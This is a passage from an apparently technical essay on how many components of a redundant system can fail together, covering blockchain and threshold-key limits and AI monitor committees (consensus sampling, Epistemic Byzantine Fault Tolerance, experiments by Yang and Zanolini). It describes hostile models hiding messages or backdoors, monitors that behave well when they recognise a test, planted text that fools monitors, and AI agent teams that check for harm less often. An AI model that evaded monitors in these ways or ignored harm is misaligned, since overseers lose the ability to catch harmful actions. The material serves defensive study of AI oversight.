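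### Other grounds for a limit of one third

Ethereum's designers have a second argument for the limit, based on cost. If the network finalises two conflicting histories, validators with at least two-thirds of the stake voted for each. The two groups share at least a third of the stake, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. Validators in both groups signed conflicting votes, and the protocol can use those signatures as proof to destroy their stake. If validators have deposited $90 billion in total, the attack costs at least $30 billion.

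This is an unusually concrete reason to expect that no more than a third of the stake will be hostile, and anyone can update it from public data. But it holds only if the attacker pays, and somebody who captures other people's validators, as the Ronin attacker did, loses nothing when the network destroys those validators' deposits. The argument also offers little reassurance about honest mistakes. Holesky's operators were not trying to attack anything, and the invalid chain could be justified without any validator voting twice.

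The penalties can favour a faulty majority. When Ethereum fails to finalise blocks for more than four voting periods, it gradually reduces the stake of validators that don't support the majority's chain, whether or not that chain is valid. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* estimates that Ethereum would expel a typical validator penalised in this way after about three weeks. An operator who runs an unusual client helps protect the network against a bug that most validators share, but may lose money if the bug occurs.

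Measured shares of client software address honest mistakes more directly. If every client has less than a third of the stake, a fault in one leaves enough sound validators to finalise the correct chain. If a client with more than two-thirds has a fault, its validators can finalise an invalid chain on their own. These shares show how much of the network would be affected if a given client failed, but not which clients would fail together. On Holesky, the shares of the three faulty clients had to be added together, and nobody had a reason to combine those three before the upgrade.

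*Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* proposes to use this diversity within each validator. Several operators running different clients would share one validator's key, and the validator would stop voting to finalise a chain if too few of them agreed. If 14% of validators worked this way and 80% of the others followed an invalid chain, that chain would receive 69% of the votes and become final. If 30% worked this way and 90% of the others followed the invalid chain, it would receive 63% and not become final. Once these shared validators hold more than a third of the stake, no chain can become final without votes from some of them.

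These figures assume that the operators disagree when something goes wrong. The proposal's example of a diverse mixture is Geth, Nethermind and Besu, the three clients that failed together. If three of four operators each ran a different one of these clients and the fourth ran Erigon, a group with a threshold of three would still have endorsed the invalid chain. The proposal does list a fault in most clients among its limitations.

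Researchers have also tried to measure shared weaknesses directly. Zanolini cites earlier work that grouped computers by their attributes, and other work that measured the vulnerabilities different systems have in common. With operating systems, researchers can count how many flaws in public security databases affect both members of a pair. These counts are the closest equivalent in computer security to the nuclear industry's records of shared failures. If two systems have hardly any flaws in common, a designer has some reason to put them in separate sets.

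Such a database contains only published flaws, and a capable attacker may know of an unpublished one. It also covers only one layer of the system. The shared causes in these three incidents were a permission that nobody had withdrawn, a supplier's website and a setting missing from a specification. Even a thorough comparison of operating systems would have revealed none of them. Evidence that components differ in one respect can justify splitting a set only if they don't share another cause of failure.

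### When a higher threshold makes a system less secure

Raising the threshold, an obvious response to an incident like Ronin's, does not always improve security. Every additional component is something else to attack, so the effect depends on what the attacker can do. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studies methods that divide a secret key among *n* components so that it stays secure even if an attacker compromises *f* of them. It calls the idea that a higher threshold directly means higher security a misconception.

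Dividing a key can make an attack easier even if the components have nothing in common. Suppose a company keeps a key on one well-guarded machine, which an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into. The company then divides the key among three ordinary machines, any two of which can use it, and the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each. The chance that the attacker captures at least two is 2.8%, nearly three times the original risk. Brandão and colleagues point out that dividing the key can also make it more secure, even though each machine is weaker, because ordinary machines may be easier to repair.

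Time matters too. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each year of capturing any given machine, independently, and nobody ever detects or repairs the damage. The chance that the attacker controls a majority is:

| Machines | Majority captured within one year | Majority captured within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 61% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 70% |

Five machines are much safer than one over one year but slightly less safe over nine, because by then the attacker has probably captured any given machine and is even more likely to have captured a majority of the five. Brandão and colleagues describe a remedy similar to restarting replicas, in which the components periodically replace their shares of the key and erase the old ones, making any shares the attacker has already stolen useless.

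A higher threshold can also improve protection against theft at the expense of availability. Suppose each of Ronin's nine validators is offline 5% of the time, independently. With a threshold of five, too few are online to approve withdrawals about 0.003% of the time. With a threshold of eight, the bridge stops whenever two or more are offline, which is about 7% of the time. Sky Mavis had chosen five to avoid such interruptions. With a threshold of eight, an attacker holding Sky Mavis's four keys and Axie DAO's would need three more to steal anything, but could block every withdrawal with just two of those five.

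## Two AI voting schemes that take the limit as an input

Researchers have proposed voting rules for AI models that resemble the ones used for key holders and blockchains. Two of these, consensus sampling and Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance, come with proofs of how much harm can get through. Both proofs depend on how many of the models are trustworthy, a number the user has to supply.

### Consensus sampling

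A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture (steganography) or plant a security flaw in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that even a superintelligent inspector could not find some of these messages and flaws by examining the output. Five monitors that vote on such an output could therefore all approve it.

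Consensus sampling instead compares the probabilities that several models give to the same output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would write the whole text. A model that is hiding a message is much more likely than an ordinary model to produce the output that carries it, so Kalai and colleagues favour outputs to which several models give similar probabilities.

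The user chooses three numbers: *k*, the number of models; *s*, the number assumed to be safe; and *R*, the maximum number of attempts. Nobody has to know which models are the safe ones. The method has four steps:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Calculate how likely each of the *k* models was to produce that output.
3. Average the *s* lowest of these probabilities, divide by the average of all *k*, and release the output with a probability equal to the result.
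4. If the output is not released, start again. After *R* failed attempts, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose the company in the running example uses five models to write its server commands and assumes that three are safe. If each of the five would write a certain command 20% of the time, the two averages are equal and the method always releases it. If one model would write a command half the time and the other four only one time in a million, the three lowest probabilities average one in a million and all five average about 10%, so the method releases the command about once in every 100,000 times it comes up.

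The guarantee follows from the third step. The chance that a given attempt produces a particular output is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying by the release probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the *s* lowest, which can't be higher than the average for any *s* models, including the safe ones. Adding this up over all harmful outputs and all *R* attempts gives:

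risk ≤ *R* × (average risk of the safest *s* models)

If each safe model has a one in a million chance of producing something harmful, then with *s* = 3 and *R* = 10 the risk is at most 10 × 0.000001, or one in 100,000, whatever the other two models do. The bound holds for any definition of "harmful", so nobody needs to specify one.

### When only two of the five are safe

If only two of the five models are safe, the third-safest may produce harmful output every time. The average risk of the safest three is then about one third, and the bound is ten times that, or about 3.3. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this bound doesn't limit the risk.

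The method can also fail badly in practice. Suppose the three hostile models always write the same harmful command. All three then give any other command a probability of zero, so its three lowest probabilities average zero and the method never releases it. The harmful command's three lowest probabilities average about one third, so each attempt releases it with that probability. Over ten attempts, the method releases the harmful command about 98% of the time and otherwise abstains. If only two models were hostile and three were safe, as the method assumes, the same attack would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding.

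If a cautious user set *s* = 2, the bound of one in 100,000 would hold with only two safe models. But the three hostile models could give a probability of zero to everything the safe ones might write, and the method would then always abstain. Kalai and colleagues can limit abstentions only when a majority of the models are safe. Treating *k* − *s* as the fault limit gives the familiar thresholds, where one sound component is enough to prevent harm but a majority is needed to get work done.

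Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of independently developed models to be safe than to certify any particular one. That seems plausible, but the proof needs a definite number of safe models, and separate development did little to keep Knight and Leveson's programs from failing together. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that assuming *s* safe models is not "inherently justified". In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Adam Kalai (2025) had no answer to how developers would obtain the safe models and left that question to other research.

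The proof also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a hostile model always writes the same harmful command but reports its probability as one in a million, and the other four models accurately report the same figure for themselves. Because the five figures match, the method releases the command whenever it picks the hostile model, which happens 20% of the time on the first attempt alone. The company would have to calculate the probabilities itself, on machines it controls, rather than accept them from a supplier.

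### The overlap it needs

How often the method abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. To measure the overlap of three safe models, take the lowest of their three probabilities for each possible output and add these up. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never write the same thing have an overlap of 0. With three safe models out of five, the chance of abstaining is at most:

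(1 − overlap/3)^*R*

With an overlap of 0.3 and ten attempts, the method abstains at most 35% of the time. Allowing 44 attempts would lower that limit to below 1% but raise the limit on risk to 4.4 in 100,000. With an overlap of 0.01 and ten attempts, the limit on abstention is 97%. Kalai and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the models improves on this trade-off in the worst case.

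Low overlap is a serious problem for long texts. Two good models may differ only in small ways, such as punctuation, but the differences accumulate, and the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method. Overlap would probably be higher for short server commands than for essays or long programs.

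Overlap also conflicts with the usual reason for trusting a group of models, which is that they are expected to fail separately. A designer who wants separate failures would train the models on different data and in different ways, which tends to make them write differently. Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards the style of one small model that is unlikely to hide anything. This should increase overlap, but any flaw in the small model might then spread to the others.

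The method suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause. Adam Kalai guessed in the talk that a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, might have a 5% chance of working on today's models. Ten times 5% is 50%, which is little protection. Some jailbreaks also work on many models at once, so there may be no safe majority. The method works better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in at least three of the five models.

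The guarantee applies to one answer at a time. Kalai and colleagues showed that hostile models can hide at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits of information in each answer, which is about 3.5 bits when *R* = 10. Over 1,000 answers, that could add up to about 3,500 bits, or more than 400 characters of plain text.

### Counting fooled monitors separately

Consensus sampling chooses what a group of models will write. Other proposals have AI models vote on an action, as the company's five monitors do. deVadoss and Artzt apply the classical 3*f* + 1 requirement unchanged to such votes. In one of their examples, several versions of an AI assistant answer the same question, and the system treats a version that breaks the safety guidelines as a Byzantine fault. *f* must therefore count both hostile models and models that have been fooled.

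deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. They concede that the guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than *f* of them, and that models with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. But they give no method for finding *f*. If a confusing command can fool two monitors at once, a system built for *f* = 1 has already exceeded its limit, even though nobody has attacked it.

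He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, separate the two kinds of failure. They call a fooled monitor's mistake an epistemic fault. Such a monitor still follows the voting rules and never votes twice. Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance uses three numbers:

- *f* is the largest number of hostile monitors.
- *e* is the largest number of rule-abiding monitors that approve the same harmful action.
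- *u* is the largest number of rule-abiding monitors whose votes are unusable when the action is good, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late.

The limits *e* and *u* come with a stated confidence, such as 95%, while *f* is absolute. He and Yu also proved that a rule based only on counting votes can't guarantee safety without some limit like *e* or a separate way of checking the answer. If a harmful action fools every monitor, it gets the same votes as a good one.

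An action goes ahead once *q* of the *n* monitors approve it, and *q* has to meet three conditions. The first prevents harm. A harmful action can get at most *f* approvals from hostile monitors and *e* from fooled ones, so the threshold has to be higher than their sum:

*q* > *f* + *e*

The second prevents the system from approving two conflicting actions. Any two groups of *q* monitors have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. If that is more than *f*, at least one member of both groups is rule-abiding, and it would not have signed both actions:

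2*q* − *n* > *f*

This condition leaves out fooled monitors, because a mistaken monitor still votes only once. For five models with *f* = 1, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting after three or four have agreed. The condition requires four, because two groups of three may share only one member, which could be the hostile one.

The third condition lets good actions through. Hostile monitors may refuse to vote and another *u* votes may be unusable, so only *n* − *f* − *u* approvals are certain:

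*q* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*

If *e* and *u* are both zero, a workable threshold exists only when *n* > 3*f*, which is the classical requirement.

### Seven clones and a mixed committee

He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two committees of seven monitors that check changes to a cloud service's access permissions. One committee is seven copies of a single model. The other uses three model families, with varied prompts and information sources. Both have *f* = 1. All the figures for *e* and *u* are invented.

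| | Seven clones | Mixed committee |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled into approving (*e*) | 5 | 2 |
| Unusable votes (*u*) | 2 | 1 |
| Threshold that prevents harm | 7 | 4 or more |
| Threshold that prevents conflicts | 5 or more | 5 or more |
| Threshold that lets good actions through | 4 or less | 5 or less |
| Workable thresholds | None | 5 |

No threshold works for the clones, because preventing harm requires a unanimous vote but a good action is guaranteed only four approvals. The mixed committee works only at a threshold of five.

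Separating *e* from *f* reduces the number of monitors the committee needs. If the designers treated the two fooled monitors in the mixed committee as hostile, as deVadoss and Artzt in effect do, *f* would be 3 and the classical rule would require ten monitors instead of seven.

The mixed committee has no margin, however. If *q* = 5, *e* = 2 and *u* = 1 stay fixed and the number of hostile monitors rises, the results are:

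| Hostile monitors | Most approvals for a harmful action | Certain approvals for a good action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | Harmful actions fail and good ones pass |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Good actions can fail |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | Harmful actions can pass |

No other threshold helps when two monitors are hostile, because the company would have to require at least five approvals to prevent harm, and a good action is certain to get only four. The company would need nine monitors to tolerate two hostile ones, and twelve to tolerate three. These figures assume that *e* and *u* stay the same as the committee grows, which seems optimistic.

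A committee that can't reach a decision may be the more common problem. In experiments for *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language-model agents, some of them deliberately made Byzantine, had to settle on a value that an honest agent had proposed at the start. Most failures occurred because the group never decided. But the company can't count on such stalls as a warning, because two hostile monitors could vote normally and block nothing until a third joined them.

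The mixed committee has seven monitors from three families, so at least three must come from the same family. If those three share hostile goals, the committee has three hostile monitors rather than one, and harmful actions can pass. Assuming *f* = 1 makes more sense for an attacker who breaks into one machine at a time. For the committee of clones, one hostile model would make *f* = 7. He and Yu nevertheless give both committees the same *f*, so their comparison shows how diversity helps against mistakes but not how it might help against hostile goals.

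The value *e* = 2 may also be too low for this committee. It is high enough only if a harmful action rarely fools every member of the largest family, which has at least three. He and Yu vary the prompts within the committee, but Nogueira and colleagues found that varied prompts did little to stop AI-written programs from failing together.

### Calibration and how long it lasts

He and Yu propose measuring *e* and *u* before the committee starts work. Testers collect actions they know are good or harmful, preferably ones a program can check. Every monitor votes on every action. The testers count how many monitors approved each harmful action and how many votes were unusable for each good one. They then choose *e* and *u* high enough that larger counts are rare, and add a margin because the number of tests is limited.

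They count approvals across the whole committee because comparing monitors in pairs isn't enough. Suppose each of three monitors approves 10% of harmful actions, and each pair jointly approves 1%, as they would if they were independent. All three might approve the same action 1% of the time, or never. If three approvals are enough for an action to go ahead, the company can't tell from the pairwise rates whether the committee is safe.

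In the example with 500 harmful actions, He and Yu set *e* so that they are 95% confident that no more than 5% of harmful actions would fool more than *e* monitors. By that standard, *e* could be 2 even if 16 of the 500 actions had each fooled more than two monitors. This is a much weaker claim than consensus sampling's one in 100,000. The true risk could be far lower, since with one hostile monitor and a threshold of five, a harmful action must fool four other monitors to pass. But the company would need more tests to show that.

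If a failure has probability *p* in each of *N* independent tests, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, so *N* tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
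| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one in a million. If the sample is too small for the intended claim, they would have testers report the weaker limit it supports.

The same rule applies to the one-in-a-million chance of failure that the consensus sampling example assumed for each safe model. Three million tests without a failure would support that figure if the testers could recognise every failure. But Kalai and colleagues designed the method to guard against hidden messages and flaws that nobody can find by inspection, so a clean test record would be poor evidence that the outputs contained none. The figure has to come from an argument about why a safe model would almost never produce them.

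He and Yu also recommend that calibration expire, typically after 30 days, after which the committee has to pass a new set of tests. The company should withdraw the calibration at once if any monitor's model, software, tools or sources of information change, or if an audit finds that a harmful action got through. Until the new tests are complete, the company would use a stricter threshold or ask people to decide. To support a limit of one in 100,000 with fresh tests every 30 days, it would need about 10,000 new harmful examples a day.

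A monitor's supplier may also update the model without telling anyone, so He and Yu suggest continually running a fixed set of checks to detect such changes. The checks could still miss small changes, especially ones that affect only rare cases.

Testing also leaves out many of the hardest cases. He and Yu exclude actions from the estimate if nobody can establish whether they are harmful, and those are probably the actions most likely to fool several monitors at once. They would add deliberately difficult tests, such as false evidence shown to every monitor or a hidden instruction that all of them read. He and Yu say an average over ordinary work is not enough, because an attacker can look for cases the testers missed. The company would need a value of *e* that holds for every action the attacker could choose, or a higher *f* that includes the monitors the attacker can influence.

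He and Yu reported no measurements of *e* or *u* for a real committee, though Zanolini and others have begun to study how real monitors fail together. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) tested a related system, a varied panel of AI monitors, on 500 scenarios involving databases, access permissions and server clusters. A single monitor approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%. The result is encouraging, but the test left out ambiguous scenarios. Even if the panel had made no mistakes on 500 different unsafe changes, the 3/*N* rule would put the upper limit on its error rate at 0.6%.

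### Why calibration can't supply *f*

The calibration estimates *e* and *u* but not *f*. He and Yu define both *e* and *u* over the rule-abiding monitors only, and treat the hostile ones as an opponent who may do anything. The testers don't know which monitors are hostile, so they can only count the votes they see. A hostile monitor that recognises a test will vote correctly.

Suppose three of the seven monitors in the mixed committee are hostile and reject every harmful test. Only the other four make mistakes during testing, and the testers find that at most two of them approve the same harmful action. They report *e* = 2, keep assuming that *f* = 1 and set the threshold at five. In deployment, the three hostile monitors approve a harmful command that also fools two others, so it goes ahead with five votes. The estimate of *e* was correct, and three million more tests of the same kind would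 not have changed it.

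## Experiments on which AI monitors fail together

He and Yu invented the numbers for their two committees, but two papers from October 2026 measured how real AI monitors fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared language models with a set of fixed rules. Zanolini varied both the model each monitor used and the evidence it read. Earlier research had found that language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes on test questions.

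### Shared mistakes on test questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

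Models from the same developer agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers matched, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. A company that buys the best model from each developer to avoid shared errors may therefore still have them.

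These results are harder to turn into a failure rate for monitors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. Two monitors that can only approve or reject always agree when both are wrong, so a safety case needs an estimate of how often both are wrong about the same command. Some of the 60% agreement may also come from tempting wrong options or from questions whose official answer is mistaken.

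*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures for forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But each error is the model's forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. If every model answered 50% to every question, their errors would match perfectly without revealing any shared blind spots. So these correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common.

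### One rule layer and four judges

Yang's experiment is closer to the company's setup of five monitors. It used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them labelled as actions a monitor should block. Five checks read the text of each action. One was a rule layer, a program with 174 patterns for recognising dangerous commands. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Claude models of different sizes (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

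| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Missed by both in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Of the 560 harmful actions, 29 got past both judges, compared with about six if the judges had failed independently. Seven got past both the rule layer and Opus, close to the eight that independent failures would produce.

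*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact relation between correlation and joint failure. If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For Haiku and Opus, ρ is about 0.43. A correlated layer still helps if it stops something the other lets through. Adding the second judge halved the number of missed actions, whereas an independent judge would have removed about nine-tenths of them.

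Yang expresses such results as "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the group's typical miss rate, that would miss as much as the group did:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, which each missed 59 actions, *n* is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or 1.32, so the two judges together were equivalent to about one and a third independent judges. For the rule layer and Opus, *n* is 2.06.

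The lowest possible value is 1 only if the layers are equally accurate. Suppose one layer misses half of all harmful actions and another misses a tenth. Even if the weaker layer missed everything the stronger one missed, the formula would give 1.54. A reader who saw only "1.5 layers" could mistake this complete overlap for partial independence, so Yang reports the lowest possible value next to each result.

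Some of the judges could also answer "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if a review counts as a miss. Changing how reviews were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A company with nobody available to review these actions should count them as misses. On that basis, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rule layer and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. They let through 19 harmful actions, and adding the rule layer cut that to two.

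Using judges from different suppliers did little to reduce shared misses. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its misses overlapped with those of the OpenAI and Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other.

Testing one layer at a time was a poor guide to what that layer added to the system. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A safety case could accurately report the improvement in the rule layer, but the system as a whole would be no safer on these cases.

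### How far to trust the near-independence

The test data favoured the rule layer. Yang's project produced both, tuned the rules on 300 of the test actions, and added missing rules after seeing failures among another 630. On these two sets the rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions. On the remaining 189 actions, which cover cloud services and similar systems, it missed 53%. Its errors there may have been largely unrelated to the judges' errors, but it still let through half of what a judge missed.

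Combining the three sets also hid some overlap in what the layers missed. Within each set, the odds that the rule layer missed an action were roughly two to four times higher when a judge had also missed it. There were too few joint misses to rule out chance, but we would expect this pattern if some actions are hard for every kind of check. On another team's collection of risky scripts, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of the rule layer and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

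Although the experiment detected no dependence between rules and judges, no pair passed the test for independence that Yang had also fixed in advance. The experiment therefore did not show that rules and judges are independent, which a safety case must show if it multiplies the two rates.

The data also could not show why the judges failed together. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that hard cases alone are enough to cause this. Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it, and found that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which other layers supplied the rating and how reviews counted. The rest could come from blind spots that the judges share, or from differences in difficulty that the rating did not capture.

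The same joint miss rate can require different remedies, depending on why the judges fail together. If they share a blind spot because of their training data, a judge trained on other data might help. If the actions are hard for any reader to judge from the text, the company needs a different kind of check or more evidence than the text contains.

The supplier can also change a judge during the test. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those only a field in the log showed the change. Versions can differ a lot in how many harmful actions they miss. Sonnet 5 missed 95, whereas Sonnet 4.6, which Yang ran later under slightly different conditions, missed 21. In both rounds, however, the judges overlapped with each other much more than with the rule layer, so that pattern seems more durable than any particular miss rate.

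None of these figures is an upper limit on an attacker's success rate, because the list of actions was fixed and nobody changed an action after seeing it fail. The 1.3% for the rule layer and Opus is an average over 560 harmful actions, seven of which got past both. An attacker who found those seven could keep sending them and succeed nearly every time. Yang also notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which would leave only the judge to catch it. Yang cites one study that used an attacker who adapted to the defences, in which Alotaibi and colleagues measured seven layers of protection around a single model and found positive correlations, from 0.30 to 0.75, for all fifteen pairs they could measure.

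### Twelve monitors and three sources of evidence

Zanolini's experiment did include attacks. An AI agent proposed to pay a supplier, and monitors checked the recipient, account, amount and reference. The evidence came from the supplier's invoice e-mail, the company's own record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal. Zanolini paired each of these three sources with four small language models, from Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba and Google, which made twelve monitors. Each monitor read one source, and all twelve read the agent's written justification for the payment.

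The attacker could forge a record in one of the sources, or plant text in a source or in the justification to influence the monitors. Some attacks aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others aimed to get a legitimate one blocked. Zanolini repeated each attack on 20 or 40 payments and recorded which monitors it fooled at least half the time. The monitors fooled by each attack formed one entry in a fail-prone system, which is a list of the sets of monitors that may fail together.

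A pilot study seemed to show that no voting rule could stop every fraud and let every good payment through, but only because it used the same list for both kinds of error when recording which sets of monitors could fail together. Two of the sets together covered all twelve monitors, which makes the task impossible if the monitors in each set can make both errors. Planted text had caused the monitors in both sets to reject good payments, but neither attack had caused them to approve a fraud.

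Zanolini therefore made one list of the sets of monitors that can falsely approve together and another of the sets that can falsely reject together. A rule that is always right exists only if no set from one list combines with a set from the other to cover every monitor.

Suppose three monitors check a payment. One language model reads the invoice, another reads the portal, and a rule engine, a program that compares account numbers and amounts, reads the company's record. One day, planted text makes both models reject a good payment, so only the rule engine approves it. On another day, an attacker forges the company's record, and only the rule engine approves the fraudulent payment. The votes are the same on both days, so no voting rule can get both right. If a second rule engine replaces the model that reads the portal, planted text or a forged record can make only one monitor vote wrongly,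 so requiring two approvals works in both cases.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini tested the two-list idea in a second study, with 6,560 new test items and hypotheses fixed before it began. False approvals depended on which source of evidence a monitor read. A forged invoice fooled the four monitors that read the invoice, whichever company had made the model, and none of the other eight. The false-approval list consisted of three sets of monitors, one for each source. Text planted in the justification did not reliably make any model approve frauds.

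This suggests a simple rule, which is to pay only if the monitors that approve have read at least two different sources. Zanolini compared it with various ways of counting votes, choosing each rule's settings on half of the attacks and testing them on the other half. All the rules in this table approved at most 0.1% of frauds:

| Rule | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from at least two sources | 0.9% |
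| Best weighted vote | 7.4% |
| Best simple count (5 of 12) | 33% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 57% |
| All twelve must approve | 99% |

Nearly all these good payments were under attack, so the figures would be lower in ordinary use. Simple counts do badly because a forged source can produce four false approvals, so a safe threshold has to be at least five. Planted text can cause eight or nine monitors to reject a good payment, leaving only three or four to approve it. If those few have read different sources, the two-source rule still lets the payment through.

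The study also tested two predictors of which monitors would fail together under attack. Sharing a source predicted joint failure well, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Making the same mistakes on payments that had not been attacked did not predict it, with a correlation of −0.11, though the monitors rarely made such mistakes, so there was little to compare. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that error correlations from ordinary test questions, or from a fixed list like Yang's, can predict joint failures when somebody is trying to cause them.

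### The condition that failed

Zanolini had also predicted that the two lists would satisfy the condition for a perfect rule, but they did not. One piece of planted text made ten of the twelve monitors reject good payments, and the two that still approved had both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two monitors approve a fraud, so no rule for combining the twelve monitors' decisions could give the right answer under every attack in the study. Zanolini had said in the research plan that such a result would count as negative, and reports it that way.

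Adding a rule engine that read the company's record solved the problem for the measured attacks. Planted text can't affect the rule engine, so it still approved the good payment, and the approvals came from two sources. In this larger group, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of good payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote. But if an attacker can forge one record and also manipulate every language model, Zanolini calculates that the company needs three rule engines on three independent records. In that case the models add nothing to the guarantee, and Zanolini concedes that they would be unnecessary for this payment task if every source were a structured record. They are more useful for checking contracts, messages and computer code, which have no matching fields to compare.

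The research plan for the second study covered the main false-approval results, the comparison between 0.9% and 7.4%, the failed condition and the group with a rule engine. It did not cover any of the tests on larger models or the original idea of separating the lists, which came from looking at the pilot data.

Those later tests used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and an open model, DeepSeek-V3.2. A forged record again fooled only the monitors that read it. Planted text in the justification made DeepSeek reject 45% of the good payments it targeted, while only one of the planted texts affected any of the other three models. Zanolini then had DeepSeek write text aimed at Opus, but that text changed none of 640 verdicts. However, when a source seemed to show signs of tampering, Opus rejected 30% of good payments, even though every field matched.

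Both lists are estimates from the attacks that Zanolini tried. When Zanolini reused 18 texts from the pilot on new payments, one text fooled a combination of monitors not contained in any set on the new false-rejection list, so the list was incomplete even within the same project. The two-source rule would still have coped with that attack. The results also come from invented payments whose three sources were independent by design. An attacker who can forge two sources defeats the two-source rule, and two sources that copy from the same database count as one.

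### Agents that check less in a team

Every monitor in these experiments judged alone. When monitors work together, having others present may change how carefully each one checks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both.

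With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

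Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. On the sepsis task, these three differences accounted for 84% of the average gap. The link was weaker on the news task. A language model assigned the labels with access to each program's final score, although it had to quote evidence for every label. Because the goals conflicted, part of the gap may reflect teams choosing to save money.

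Srinivasan and colleagues found that adding reviewers did not reliably help. They tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best approach combined a written safety specification from the manager with one agent that was responsible for safety and had permission to change any file.

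For a redundancy argument, this means a monitor's error rate may depend on how many other monitors there are. Suppose each of the company's five monitors misses 10% of harmful commands when working alone, and 20% when it knows that four others are checking. Even if their errors remain independent, the chance that all five miss a command rises from 1 in 100,000 to 32 in 100,000. The company can avoid this by not telling the monitors about each other, or account for it by measuring their error rates in the arrangement it will use. All the teams in the study ran on Claude models, and the agents were building software rather than approving commands, so the size of the effect on monitors is unknown.

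### What changes if a monitor is hostile

All these experiments concern monitors that make mistakes or that an attacker has fooled. Zanolini's theory also has room for hostile ones. Let *a* be the largest number of monitors that an attack can fool into approving a bad action, *r* the largest number it can fool into rejecting a good one, and *b* the number of hostile monitors. A vote that is right every time then needs:

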